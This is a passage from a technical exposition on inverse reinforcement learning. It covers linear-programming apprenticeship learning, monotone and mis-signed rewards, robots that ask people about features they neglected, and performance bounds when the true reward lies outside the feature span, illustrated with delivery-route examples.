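*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaces the rounds with a single linear program. The unknowns are the smallest gain, B, and, for each state s and action a, the expected discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s, written x(s, a). The program maximises B subject to three conditions.

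- For each feature i, the total Σ φ_i(s, a)x(s, a) exceeds the demonstrator's by at least B.
- The visits to each state equal its probability of being the starting state plus γ times the expected arrivals from all states.
- No x(s, a) is negative.

The learner then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. This gives a single policy that depends only on the current state, so the learner doesn't need to draw a policy at random before each trajectory. But the program requires the transition probabilities.

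Syed and colleagues timed both methods on grids until the learner reached 95% of the demonstrator's value. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 regions, the linear program took 589 seconds and the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 1,470. On a 48 by 48 grid with one region per cell, they took 11 and 1,128 seconds.

The linear program did less well with poor demonstrators. In a driving simulator, each of three demonstrators was optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The table gives the average value of each policy over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

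| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The random weights evidently didn't sum to 1, because if they had, no average could exceed 6.7, so only comparisons within a row are informative. Since no policy can beat these demonstrators on their best feature, the largest possible B is zero. Any policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature, including the demonstrator's own policy, then solves the linear program. Multiplicative weights has the same formal guarantee but seems to choose better among the tied policies.

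### Rewards that are monotone but not linear

Non-negative weights imply that a state with at least as much of every feature has at least as high a reward. A reward with this property is called monotone, and it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For instance, a homeowner may barely mind the first unit of grass that a robot crosses but strongly object to the fourth.

For such rewards, a better total on every feature no longer guarantees a better policy. Suppose the reward at each step is the square root of a single feature. Over two steps, feature values of 0.5 and 0.5 total 1, and values of 1 and 0.1 total 1.1. But their square roots total 1.41 and 1.32, so the lower feature total earns more reward. The game's guarantee fails because the game compares only feature totals. The square root has diminishing returns, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) includes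 in its theoretical model, along with non-negative feature weights and monotone rewards.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, recover part of the guarantee by comparing the learner with each demonstration instead of with their average. For features that are costs, they penalise the learner by

Σ_k max(0, α_k(f_k − f̃_k) + 1),

where f_k is the learner's total for feature k, f̃_k is the demonstration's total, and the α_k are positive numbers chosen during training. The penalty is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on every feature by at least 1/α_k. If every α_k is 1, route C has a penalty of 0 against a demonstration of D, and D has a penalty of 2 against itself, because it merely equals the demonstration.

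A zero penalty guarantees an improvement for any cost that is a non-negative sum of increasing functions of the trajectory's totals. This guarantee doesn't cover functions applied at every step, like the square root above. A zero penalty may also be impossible to achieve. If the person demonstrates both A and B, the learner would need a route that takes under 3 minutes and crosses a negative amount of grass. Shah and colleagues still report that, on simulated tasks, their method beats demonstrations on every feature much more often than existing imitation methods do.

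Other recent work learns monotone functions from ratings or comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) assume only that a better score on any criterion never lowers the overall rating. They prove that for some such functions, the best linear model is as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor. They also cite an interview study on allocating kidneys in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

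Their method fits a monotone function with a penalty for departing from a linear one, and sets the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out data. On hotel ratings, it reduced the error in estimating the underlying preferences by up to 69% compared with linear regression with non-negative weights, but predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly because the ratings were so noisy. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) learns from pairwise comparisons and relies on a 1997 theorem that monotone networks can approximate any continuous, bounded monotone function with bounded partial derivatives.

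### Wrong signs and changing signs

All these methods depend on the designer choosing the right signs. Suppose a designer reuses the delivery robot's list for a robot that walks a dog, for which time outdoors and grass are both good. If the true weights are 1 per minute and 0.75 per unit of grass, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 6, 6, 4.75 and 6.5, so the owner demonstrates D. With both signs wrong, the game selects C, the worst of the four routes, and guarantees that it is better than D. A learner that only matched the features of D would have done as well as the owner.

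The positive v* could have served as a warning. It means that no permitted weights explain the demonstrations, either because the person chose badly or because the designer assumed the wrong sign for a weight or left a feature off the list. In the game, a positive v* is always treated as the person's mistake. That seems reasonable for a driver who rams other cars, but I would want someone to look at the demonstrations before the robot departs from them.

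Designers can also get a sign wrong by looking at correlations. Syed describes the assumption as requiring features that are positively correlated with reward, but the correct sign depends on a feature's effect when the others stay the same. If each minute lowers the reward by 1 and each unit of grass lowers it by 1.5, the two slower routes have an average reward of −7 and the two faster ones −7.25. The slower routes do better on average because they cross less grass.

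A method that uses the assumed signs without strictly enforcing them may tolerate some errors. *Regularization in directable environments with application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) uses the signs to pull the weights towards one another, so that the model approaches equal weights when there is little data. When the signs were known, this method beat several standard linear models, including one that forces weights to be non-negative. Lichtenberg and Şimşek report that it also outperformed the alternatives under diverse conditions when information about the signs was unreliable or absent.

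A more basic objection is that no single sign is right for the weights of many features. More speed is good up to a point and dangerous beyond it. More distance to the car ahead is safer at first, but a very long gap only holds up traffic. Neither a constant weight on the raw feature nor any other monotone function of it can describe such a preference.

When a feature's weight has no clear sign, the usual solution is to split the feature into ranges. For example, a designer could replace the distance to the car ahead with two features, the number of metres below 30 and the number above 60. Both clearly have negative weights, and the reward is still a weighted sum. Shi and Knox likewise put non-linear effects into the features themselves.

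Splitting the feature in two also helps with the square-root reward. One feature can add up the part of each value up to 0.5, and the other the part above 0.5. The values 0.5 and 0.5 then total 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, while the values 1 and 0.1 total 0.6 and 0.5. Neither pair is higher on both features, so the game no longer treats the second pair as an improvement on the first.

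The reply works only if the designer knows where the sign changes. A safe gap is longer in rain, so the list needs separate ranges for wet and dry roads, and drivers disagree about which gaps are too short. If the designer can't say whether more distance is good between 30 and 60 metres, the list has to include both the feature for that range and its negation. The learner must then match the demonstrator's total for that feature exactly, and v* falls to zero.

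## Asking people about features they taught poorly

The robot may know that grass is bad but not how many minutes it should spend to avoid it, and the demonstrations may not settle this either. The flight of stairs on route D was underspecified in the same way. The robot can go back to the person and ask about such features if it can identify them.

### Indifference and inattention

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the distance to the laptop differs from one demonstration to the next. The person may not mind how close the cup gets, or they may mind but have been too busy with the cup to show it.

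To describe this, Merker and colleagues change the Boltzmann model so that each feature has its own confidence value, instead of one value for the whole reward:

p(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + β_kw_kφ_k(τ)).

Here β_i measures how consistently the person attended to feature i. If β_i is zero, the feature drops out of the formula and every value of w_i fits the demonstrations equally well. The feature also drops out if w_i is zero. Suppose a person's true weights are −1 per minute and −1 per unit of grass, but they aren't watching for grass. They take A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.03, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as someone who doesn't care about grass.

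Partial attention also makes the weights harder to infer. With one β for the whole reward, noisy choices determine the ratio of the weights but not their size. If each feature has its own β, the choices depend only on the products β_iw_i, so they don't determine the ratio either. For example, a weight of −1 on grass with a β of 0.5 gives the same choices as a weight of −0.5 with a β of 1.

### From variance to a question

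Merker and colleagues infer attention from how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. In the example above, the person isn't watching for grass, and its variance is about 2.0. It would be about 1.0 if they were. Whether 2.0 counts as high depends on the feature and the task, so the method first simulates both cases.

1. Simulate a demonstrator for every subset of the features, who attends to the features in that subset and ignores the rest. Each one gives 20 demonstrations. Draw 10 of these at random, record the variance of each feature, and repeat this 500 times. The results give two reference distributions for each feature, one for when the demonstrator attends to it and one for when they don't.
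2. Ask a language model which features matter for the task, and set the others aside.
3. Compute the variance of each remaining feature across the real person's demonstrations.
4. For each subset of features, work out how probable these variances would be if the person had neglected exactly that subset. Combine this with the prior and pick the most probable subset.
5. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
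6. Fit the weights to the old and new demonstrations together.

Step 4 multiplies the probabilities of the separate variances, which assumes that the variances are independent given what the person attended to. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, which is one reason for the filter in step 2. However, if the features are also independent under the prior, the most probable subset contains exactly the features that are more likely neglected than not, so there is no need to list the subsets.

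The filter queries GPT-5.2 about one feature at a time. The question is whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and the prompt includes an instruction to leave out doubtful cases.

Step 6 uses maximum entropy with a confidence value, β_i, for each feature in each set of demonstrations. In the original set, β_i is low for the neglected features and high for the others, and these are reversed in the new set. Each weight's gradient is β_i times the difference between the observed and expected totals for that feature, so the learner estimates each weight mainly from the demonstrations in which the person presumably attended to that feature.

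The trade-off between old and new features depends on how careful the person is assumed to have been about each. The method uses the same high value of β for both sets, as if the person had been as careful about minutes the first time as about grass the second time. If they were twice as careful about grass after the robot mentioned it, the learner would double the penalty on grass.

### A coffee cup in simulation and on a real arm

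The simulated task used an arm with seven joints and four relevant features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. Each simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then gave up to five more while attending only to the features the robot named. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

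Over five random seeds, the method beat two baselines that asked about randomly chosen features, no matter which single feature the demonstrator had neglected. It also came close to a version that knew the neglected features in advance. When the demonstrator ignored height above the table, there was little to improve, because attending to the other three features had already produced good trajectories. Merker and colleagues then added four features that didn't affect the true reward, the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. With the filter, the method still matched or beat the baselines in every case. The simulated people followed the same attention model that the learner assumed, so these results show only that the method works when that model is right.

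In the user study, 12 participants gave 216 demonstrations by guiding a real Franka arm by hand. The researchers compared three ways of asking: a request alone, a request after participants watched the robot carry out its current best path, and an explanation that named the neglected feature.

| Request | Change in normalised reward | Workload, 0–100 | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
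| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two requests was statistically significant, unlike the differences in workload and preference. But the explanation had another advantage, because the learner used the attention weighting only in that condition. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit therefore depended on combining the explanation with the weighting, and the study doesn't establish that the demonstrations themselves were better.

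When the explanation named the distance to the person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as they did without guidance, which suggests that they paid less attention to the features it left out. The average for the named feature barely changed (0.418 against 0.412), but its spread across participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Merker and colleagues attribute this wider spread to the wording, because some participants understood uncertainty about a distance as a request to show a safe working distance, while others tried to stay as far away as possible. If a learner pooled these demonstrations, the variance rule would tend to misclassify this disagreement as inattention.

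The study tested the request but not the diagnosis, since the explanation always named the right feature.

### Choosing informative comparisons

Asking for new demonstrations gives more work to a person who has already struggled to teach the feature. Choosing between two trajectories takes less effort, and the robot can select which two to show.

Earlier researchers had studied how to choose such pairs for linear rewards. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) picked the comparison expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that two identical trajectories achieve the highest possible score on this criterion, although the answer reveals nothing. It used information gain instead, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the average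 uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each minute and by either 0.5 or 1.5 for each unit of grass, with equal probability. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a choice between A and B gains 0.41 bits, where one bit would settle which penalty is right, and a choice between two copies of A gains nothing. Volume removal gives the two copies a higher score, 0.5 compared with 0.48 for A and B. In user studies with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) used demonstrations to form an initial belief about the weights and then refined it with comparisons.

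That initial belief can be wrong about the features the person neglected, and the first few questions then go towards correcting it. In a follow-up paper (*Asking Smarter Questions*), Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) remove the unreliable parts of the belief before asking any questions. They summarise the belief from the demonstrations as a Gaussian distribution over the weights and edit it using the first paper's diagnosis.

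For features the person taught well, the Gaussian keeps its mean and covariance. For neglected features it becomes flat, so the demonstrations no longer make any value of the weight more likely than another (though the weight vector's length still can't exceed 1). For irrelevant features it has a mean of zero and a narrow spread. GPT-5.2 classifies each feature ten times, and the more often it classifies a feature as irrelevant, the narrower the spread. If it classifies the apple as irrelevant eight times, the precision (inverse variance) of the apple's weight is 0.8 times the typical precision of the well-taught weights.

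The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the robot tends to show trajectories that differ in those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then sets β to zero for all the other features and treats the answer as a judgement about the named feature alone.

### What the comparisons recovered

The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of the relevant features, which gave 20 cases. Merker and colleagues compared the edited prior with the standard approach, which leaves the belief from the demonstrations unchanged. On average, the edited prior's normalised reward was 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten.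 The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the improvement seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected ones. Without the edits, the Gaussian summary performed slightly worse than the original belief. If the method wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate, and the robot performs worse until the answers replace it.

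Telling the simulated person what to focus on had mixed effects. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers give the sign of that feature's weight but not how it compares with the other weights. In the route example, a person who considers only grass when choosing between A and B chooses A whether a unit of grass is worth ten seconds or ten minutes. As the learner becomes surer about grass, its weight grows, and the limit on the total length of the weights forces the others to shrink.

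A different question would still compare the features. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people which of two trajectories they preferred and which feature mattered most to the choice. Suppose trajectory C takes one minute less than D and crosses one less unit of grass. If someone dislikes both, we learn nothing new when they choose C. But if they name grass as the main reason, they probably dislike a unit of grass more than a minute of travel. In a driving study with 10 participants, people preferred the trajectory learned with these extra answers 74% of the time over the one learned from comparisons alone.

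The follow-up's user study had 12 participants, who each answered ten questions on each of two tasks in four conditions: with and without the edited prior, and with and without an explanation. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts when used alone, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in the simulations.

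Without the edited prior, explanations eventually made the standard method worse in simulation but improved it with real people. Perhaps real people find it hard to weigh four features at once, whereas simulated people could always apply their full reward. Ten questions may also be too few for the later decline to appear.

As in the first study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. A simulated demonstrator provided the initial demonstrations, and participants heard all four goals before they answered. The results therefore support asking about a neglected feature once it has been identified, but they don't show how often the robot would identify the right feature from a real person's teaching.

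Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of the earlier group, who had guided the arm by hand after an explanation. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

### When the variance misleads

A feature can stay constant because the scene never varied it. For example, the robot rings the customer's doorbell once on every route, so the number of rings has zero variance even if nobody has thought about the doorbell. If the simulated demonstrators act in the same scene, both reference distributions are concentrated at zero and the choice depends only on the prior. If they act in more varied scenes, the robot interprets zero variance as careful attention and has no reason to ask. Merker and colleagues mention poor coverage as a cause of underspecification, but their simulations produced underspecification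 only by making demonstrators ignore a feature.

Asking a question might not help here. Another demonstration in the same scene would also include only one ring of the doorbell, and a comparison helps only if the robot can show two trajectories that differ in the feature. In the follow-up's kitchen example, trajectories that kept a knife away from both the stove and a cat were uncommon, so only a few comparisons could help the robot learn to balance the two.

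A feature that a person neglects can stay constant because of another feature they care about. Someone who cares only about time and always takes B crosses exactly 4 units of grass on every trip, so the variance of grass is zero, although 4 units is the worst value available. The method doesn't use the average, which would have been a clue to the neglect. Its reference distributions include simulated people who hurry and ignore grass, but mix them with simulated people who ignore both features, and the independence assumption prevents the method from using the link between time and grass.

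High variance has the opposite problem, because the person may really be indifferent. Economists who study consumer choices face the same difficulty when they estimate how many people ignore an attribute, such as price. They often fit a model in which one group gives the attribute a weight of zero and everyone else shares a single other weight. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues found in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013) that this model confuses ignoring an attribute with caring little about it. When they let the weights vary more freely between people, the estimated share who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

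The reference distributions can't separate these cases either, because a simulated demonstrator with a β of zero behaves just like one with a weight of zero. Merker and colleagues instead rely on the language model's filter and the follow-up question. The filter removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, so it fails for anyone with unusual tastes. In the first method, the robot never asks about a feature the filter removes. In the second, the edited prior only pulls the feature's weight towards zero, so the person's answers can still change it, unless the person was told in an explanation to focus on something else.

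Asking people to focus on one of the remaining features implies that it matters. Someone who is told to "focus on the laptop" but doesn't care about it may invent a preference to be helpful. If they choose the trajectory with the steadier cup instead, the learner will attribute the choice to the laptop because it has set β to zero for the cup. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters, but neither study tested this. An "about equal" option, which Bıyık and colleagues offered in their simulations, would also let an indifferent person answer accurately.

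Both methods start from a list of candidate features and can't name anything outside it. In the kitchen example, the stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still appear far away. A person asked about "distance to the stove" may well be thinking of the edge, but their answer can only change the weight on distance to the centre.

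## How much performance is lost when the reward lies outside the span

If the true reward depends on something the features don't measure, a learner can match the demonstrator's features perfectly and still perform worse than the demonstrator. The feature-matching guarantee then needs an extra term for the residual, the part of the reward that no weighted sum of the features reproduces.

### Adding the residual to the guarantee

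Write the true reward as R(s) = w·φ(s) + ε(s), where w has length at most 1, and let ‖ε‖∞ be the largest absolute value of ε(s) in any state. Suppose the learner's policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance η of the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's value minus the learner's is

w·(μ_E − μ(π̃)) + E_demonstrator[Σ γ^t ε(s_t)] − E_learner[Σ γ^t ε(s_t)].

The part with w is at most η, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. At every step ε(s) lies between −‖ε‖∞ and ‖ε‖∞, and the discounts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so neither sum of residuals can exceed ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Therefore

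loss ≤ η + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

The loss reaches this limit only if the demonstrator spends all its time where the residual is highest and the learner spends all its time where the residual is lowest.

There are many ways to split a reward into w·φ(s) and ε(s). The bound holds for all of them, so the split with the smallest residual gives the tightest bound, and the learner doesn't need to find it. A residual that is the same in every state causes no loss, because it adds the same amount to both policies' returns. We can therefore replace 2‖ε‖∞ with the gap between the highest and lowest residuals, which is never larger.

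Suppose the delivery robot records only minutes, while the true reward is −1 per minute and −1 per unit of grass. The person chooses C, which takes 4 minutes and earns −5. The robot can also average 4 minutes by choosing B and D half the time each, but it then crosses 3 units of grass and earns −7 on average, 2 less than the person.

The robot makes a single choice, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out of the bound. With a weight of −1 on minutes, the residuals for the four routes are 0, −4, −1 and −2, a gap of 4 between the largest and smallest. With a weight of zero, the residuals are the full rewards, −6, −7, −5 and −7, and the gap is 2. The loss is therefore at most 2, and the mixture of B and D reaches that limit.

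### Graceful degradation in numbers

Abbeel and Ng call this proportional loss a "graceful degradation of performance". They give no proof in the conference paper, and their statement leaves out the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the loss from the residual is at most a fraction ‖ε‖∞ of this range.

| Largest residual | Cost at γ = 0.9 (values from −10 to 10) | Cost at γ = 0.99 (values from −100 to 100) | Share of the range |
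|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 0.2 | at most 2 | 1% |
| 0.1 | at most 2 | at most 20 | 10% |
| 1 | at most 20 | at most 200 | 100% |

A residual of 1 makes the bound empty, because no two policies can differ by more than the full range.

Syed and Schapire's theorem includes an explicit term for this loss, 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where the representation error ε_R is the largest residual left by the best permitted weights. More demonstrations or more rounds of their algorithm reduce the other errors but not this one. But their learner can outperform the demonstrator, which may make up for the loss. If the game value v* is 5 and the residual lowers performance by at most 2, the learner is still at least 3 better than the demonstrator, before subtracting the other errors.

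The permitted weights are non-negative, so a wrong sign also counts as representation error. Suppose the true reward is a single feature with values from −1 to 1, and the designer lists only its negation. The weights must sum to 1, so the only permitted reward is the negation of the true one, and ε_R is 2.

More recent guarantees have the same limit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss under any test reward in an assumed class by the largest loss over that class, which the learner tries to make small. The bound doesn't apply to rewards outside the class. The paper also warns that bounds may be vacuous under misspecification, if the assumed class can't produce trajectories close to the demonstrator's.

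### Rare states and small rewards

The largest residual depends on the worst state, even if the agent rarely visits it. Suppose a car's features describe the reward perfectly except in one state, where the car hits a cyclist and the residual is −1. The gap between the highest and lowest residuals is 1, so at γ = 0.99 the bound allows a loss of 100. If the car spends one step in a thousand in that state, the loss is about 0.1. The bound can't rule out the larger loss because the features don't include the collision, so matching them doesn't limit how often it happens.

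The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare but important states. A careful driver never hits a cyclist, so the residual is zero in every recorded state, and a designer who checks the features against the demonstrations would find a perfect fit. To get a useful bound, the designer needs a separate limit on how often the car can enter such states.

A small residual can also be misleading if the rewards themselves are small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that two rewards can be almost equal in every state and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying any reward that distinguishes between policies by a tiny number and pairing the result with its negative gives an example. If the true reward varies only between −0.01 and 0.01, the all-zero reward leaves a residual of 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the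 performance loss is then at most 2, but all values lie between −1 and 1, so 2 is the full range.

They therefore use another distance between rewards, one that ignores potential shaping and any change that leaves each action's average reward the same. Both rewards are then scaled to the same length before they are compared. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 when one reward is the negative of the other.

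### Teaching risk

The largest residual doesn't show which part of the reward the learner is missing. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies this with a model in which the demonstrator knows the right features and the learner sees only some of them. The true reward is w*·φ(s), with w* of length 1. The learner observes A_L φ(s) instead of φ(s), where the matrix A_L is the learner's "worldview". The matrix may pick out some of the features or mix them.

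The kernel of A_L, written ker A_L, contains every change in the features that the learner can't see, meaning every v with A_L v = 0. The teaching risk is

ρ(A_L; w*) = max w*·v, over all v in ker A_L with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

This is the length of the part of w* that lies in the unseen directions. It is 0 when the learner's features can express the true reward and 1 when the learner sees nothing that affects that reward.

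If the learner matches everything it can see, any remaining difference in feature expectations lies in the kernel. The definition then gives

loss ≤ ρ(A_L; w*) · ‖μ_E − μ(π̃)‖.

Haug and colleagues' first theorem covers an imperfect match. If ‖A_L(μ_E − μ(π̃))‖ < η, then

|value of the demonstrator − value of π̃| < η/σ(A_L) + ρ(A_L; w*) · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A_L) is the smallest factor by which A_L scales a vector orthogonal to its kernel. The proof splits the difference in feature expectations into visible and unseen parts. The visible part has length less than η/σ(A_L), so it changes the value by less than that. The unseen part has length at most diam μ(Π) and changes the value by at most ρ per unit of length.

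The robot that records only minutes has the worldview A_L = (1, 0), whose kernel contains all changes in grass alone. The true weights (−1, −1), scaled to length 1, are about (−0.71, −0.71), so the teaching risk is 0.71. The mixture of B and D crosses 2 more units of grass than C, so the bound for a perfect match is 0.71 × 2 ≈ 1.41. With the original weights, the bound is 2, which equals the actual loss.

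The theorem's bound is much looser. Routes A and B are the furthest apart, at a distance of 5, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.71 × 5 ≈ 3.5, or 5 after undoing the scaling. The best and worst routes differ by only 2 in reward.

Recording fewer features doesn't always raise the teaching risk. A robot that records only the sum of minutes and grass has a teaching risk of zero here, because the true reward is −1 times that sum.

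The same split of w* relates the teaching risk ρ to the residual. The part of w* orthogonal to the kernel gives a reward that the learner can express, and the part in the kernel gives the residual. The residual in state s is therefore at most ρ‖φ(s)‖, so a low teaching risk implies a small residual when the features are bounded.

Teaching risk also depends on units. If the designer measures grass in units a tenth as large, every route's grass value becomes ten times larger and the weight on grass becomes −0.1. The teaching risk drops from 0.71 to 0.10, although the robot can still lose 2 by matching minutes alone. Teaching risk therefore means little unless one also knows how widely the unseen features can vary. Neu and Szepesvári raised the same objection about units in feature matching.

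### A corridor with one visible cell

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can observe only whether it is in the middle cell, which has zero reward, so the teaching risk is 1.

The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. A learner that heads left and alternates between the first two cells spends just as much time in the middle cell, so it matches the demonstrator perfectly on the learner's features, but its average reward is −0.75.

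The demonstrator can reduce the danger by following a suboptimal policy. If it goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, it averages 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that matches it alternates between the second and third cells and averages −0.25. In the follow-up paper *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) let the demonstrator account for the learner's own preferences, which can represent a mismatched worldview. They report significant improvements over demonstrations that ignore those preferences.

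Teaching risk also limits how bad the best policy can look to the learner. Haug and colleagues show that, under some reward of length 1 that the learner can express, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A_L‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A_L‖ is the most that A_L can stretch a vector. For the robot that sees only minutes, this allows C to look up to 5 minutes too slow. It is actually 1 minute slower than B.

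They also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every such reward. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, but the four routes form a shape with corners, so the result need not hold for them. For example, if the penalty per unit of grass is only 0.2, the person takes B, and B can also be the best route for a robot that sees only minutes, even though its teaching risk is about 0.2.

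### Performance against teaching risk

Haug and colleagues tested how much teaching risk matters in practice on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each. For every number of observed features from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldviews. Each learner then used Abbeel and Ng's projection method to match a demonstrator that was optimal under random reward weights. They repeated the experiment for several discount factors.

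The learners' performance varied less as teaching risk fell, as the theorem suggests. But many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general". High-risk learners did better when the discount factor γ was larger. With little discounting, a learner can still benefit from a distant reward, so it needs to know about only one good place. With heavy discounting, it has to find good places nearby, which requires a more complete view of the rewards.

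These results are hard to apply to a designer's list because the worldviews are random. A random mixture usually contains a little of every feature, while a designer who forgets grass leaves it out completely. A random worldview also has to be nearly complete before its risk is low. On average, the squared risk is the share of dimensions the learner can't see, so a learner that sees 75 of the 100 still has a risk of about 0.5.

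### A probability instead of a distance

A designer may not know how large the residual is but may have some idea of how likely the list is to be complete. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a guarantee based on this probability. The designer chooses a set of likely rewards, which could be the feature span, and a model of how a reward leads to behaviour, such as the Boltzmann model. The model may be wrong about the demonstrator, as long as any reward in the set that explains the behaviour under the model is equivalent to the reward in the set that produced it.

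Suppose the true reward lies in the set with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always returns a reward from the set if one fits. If the model is adequate, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

If the designer is 90% sure that the list is complete, the result has a 90% chance of being correct. In the other 10% of cases, the loss could be anywhere from zero to the full range. The distance bounds limit the loss in those cases when the residual is small. They are probably more useful for hand-designed features, because a person's reward is unlikely to be exactly linear in a short list. The two approaches can also be combined. If the designer is 90% sure that the residual is at most 0.02, then at γ = 0.99 a learner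 that matches the demonstrator exactly has at least a 90% chance of losing no more than 4.

The condition on the model is strict. Assuming that the person is optimal is not enough to learn the ranking, even if the feature list is known to be complete, because penalties of 1 and 0.5 per unit of grass both explain the choice of C but rank A and B in opposite orders. The Boltzmann model does better. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using it with the wrong β still recovers the right ranking if the rest of the model is correct.

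Restricting the set of rewards can also remove some errors. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor generally can't guarantee an optimal policy. But if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, caution that such restrictions help only if the true reward is in the set.

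### What the guarantees assume

The distance bounds, like the guarantee they extend, hold only in the demonstrator's environment, and a missing feature can reduce performance more on a new map. Skalse and Abate's guarantee also holds for only one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor, although the starting state can change. It assumes unlimited data, whereas the distance bounds can include sampling error in η.

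The distance bounds also require the robot's policy to match the demonstrator, and a robot that maximises a learned reward may not do so. Suppose a unit of grass costs 1.5, so C earns −5.5. A robot whose only feature is minutes loses at most 3 if it averages 4 minutes, like the person. But if it has learned only that minutes are bad, it takes B every time, earns −9 and loses 3.5. The extra 0.5 arises because its trips take 3 minutes instead of 4.

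## How a missing feature distorts the learned weights

A missing feature can make a learner give the wrong weights to the features it has. If routes that cross grass also tend to pass something the robot can't detect, the learned weight on grass reflects the effect of both. The resulting weights may fit the demonstrations and then fail on a map where the two don't occur together.

### A playground the robot can't detect

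Suppose the delivery robot records only minutes and grass. The person's true costs are 1 per minute, 0.5 per unit of grass and 2 for passing a playground. The table gives the true cost of each route at two sites, which differ only in which routes pass the playground.

| Route | Minutes, grass | Cost if B, C and D pass the playground | Cost if A, B and C pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | 6 | 8 |
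| B | (3, 4) | 7 | 7 |
| C | (4, 1) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| D | (5, 2) | 8 | 6 |

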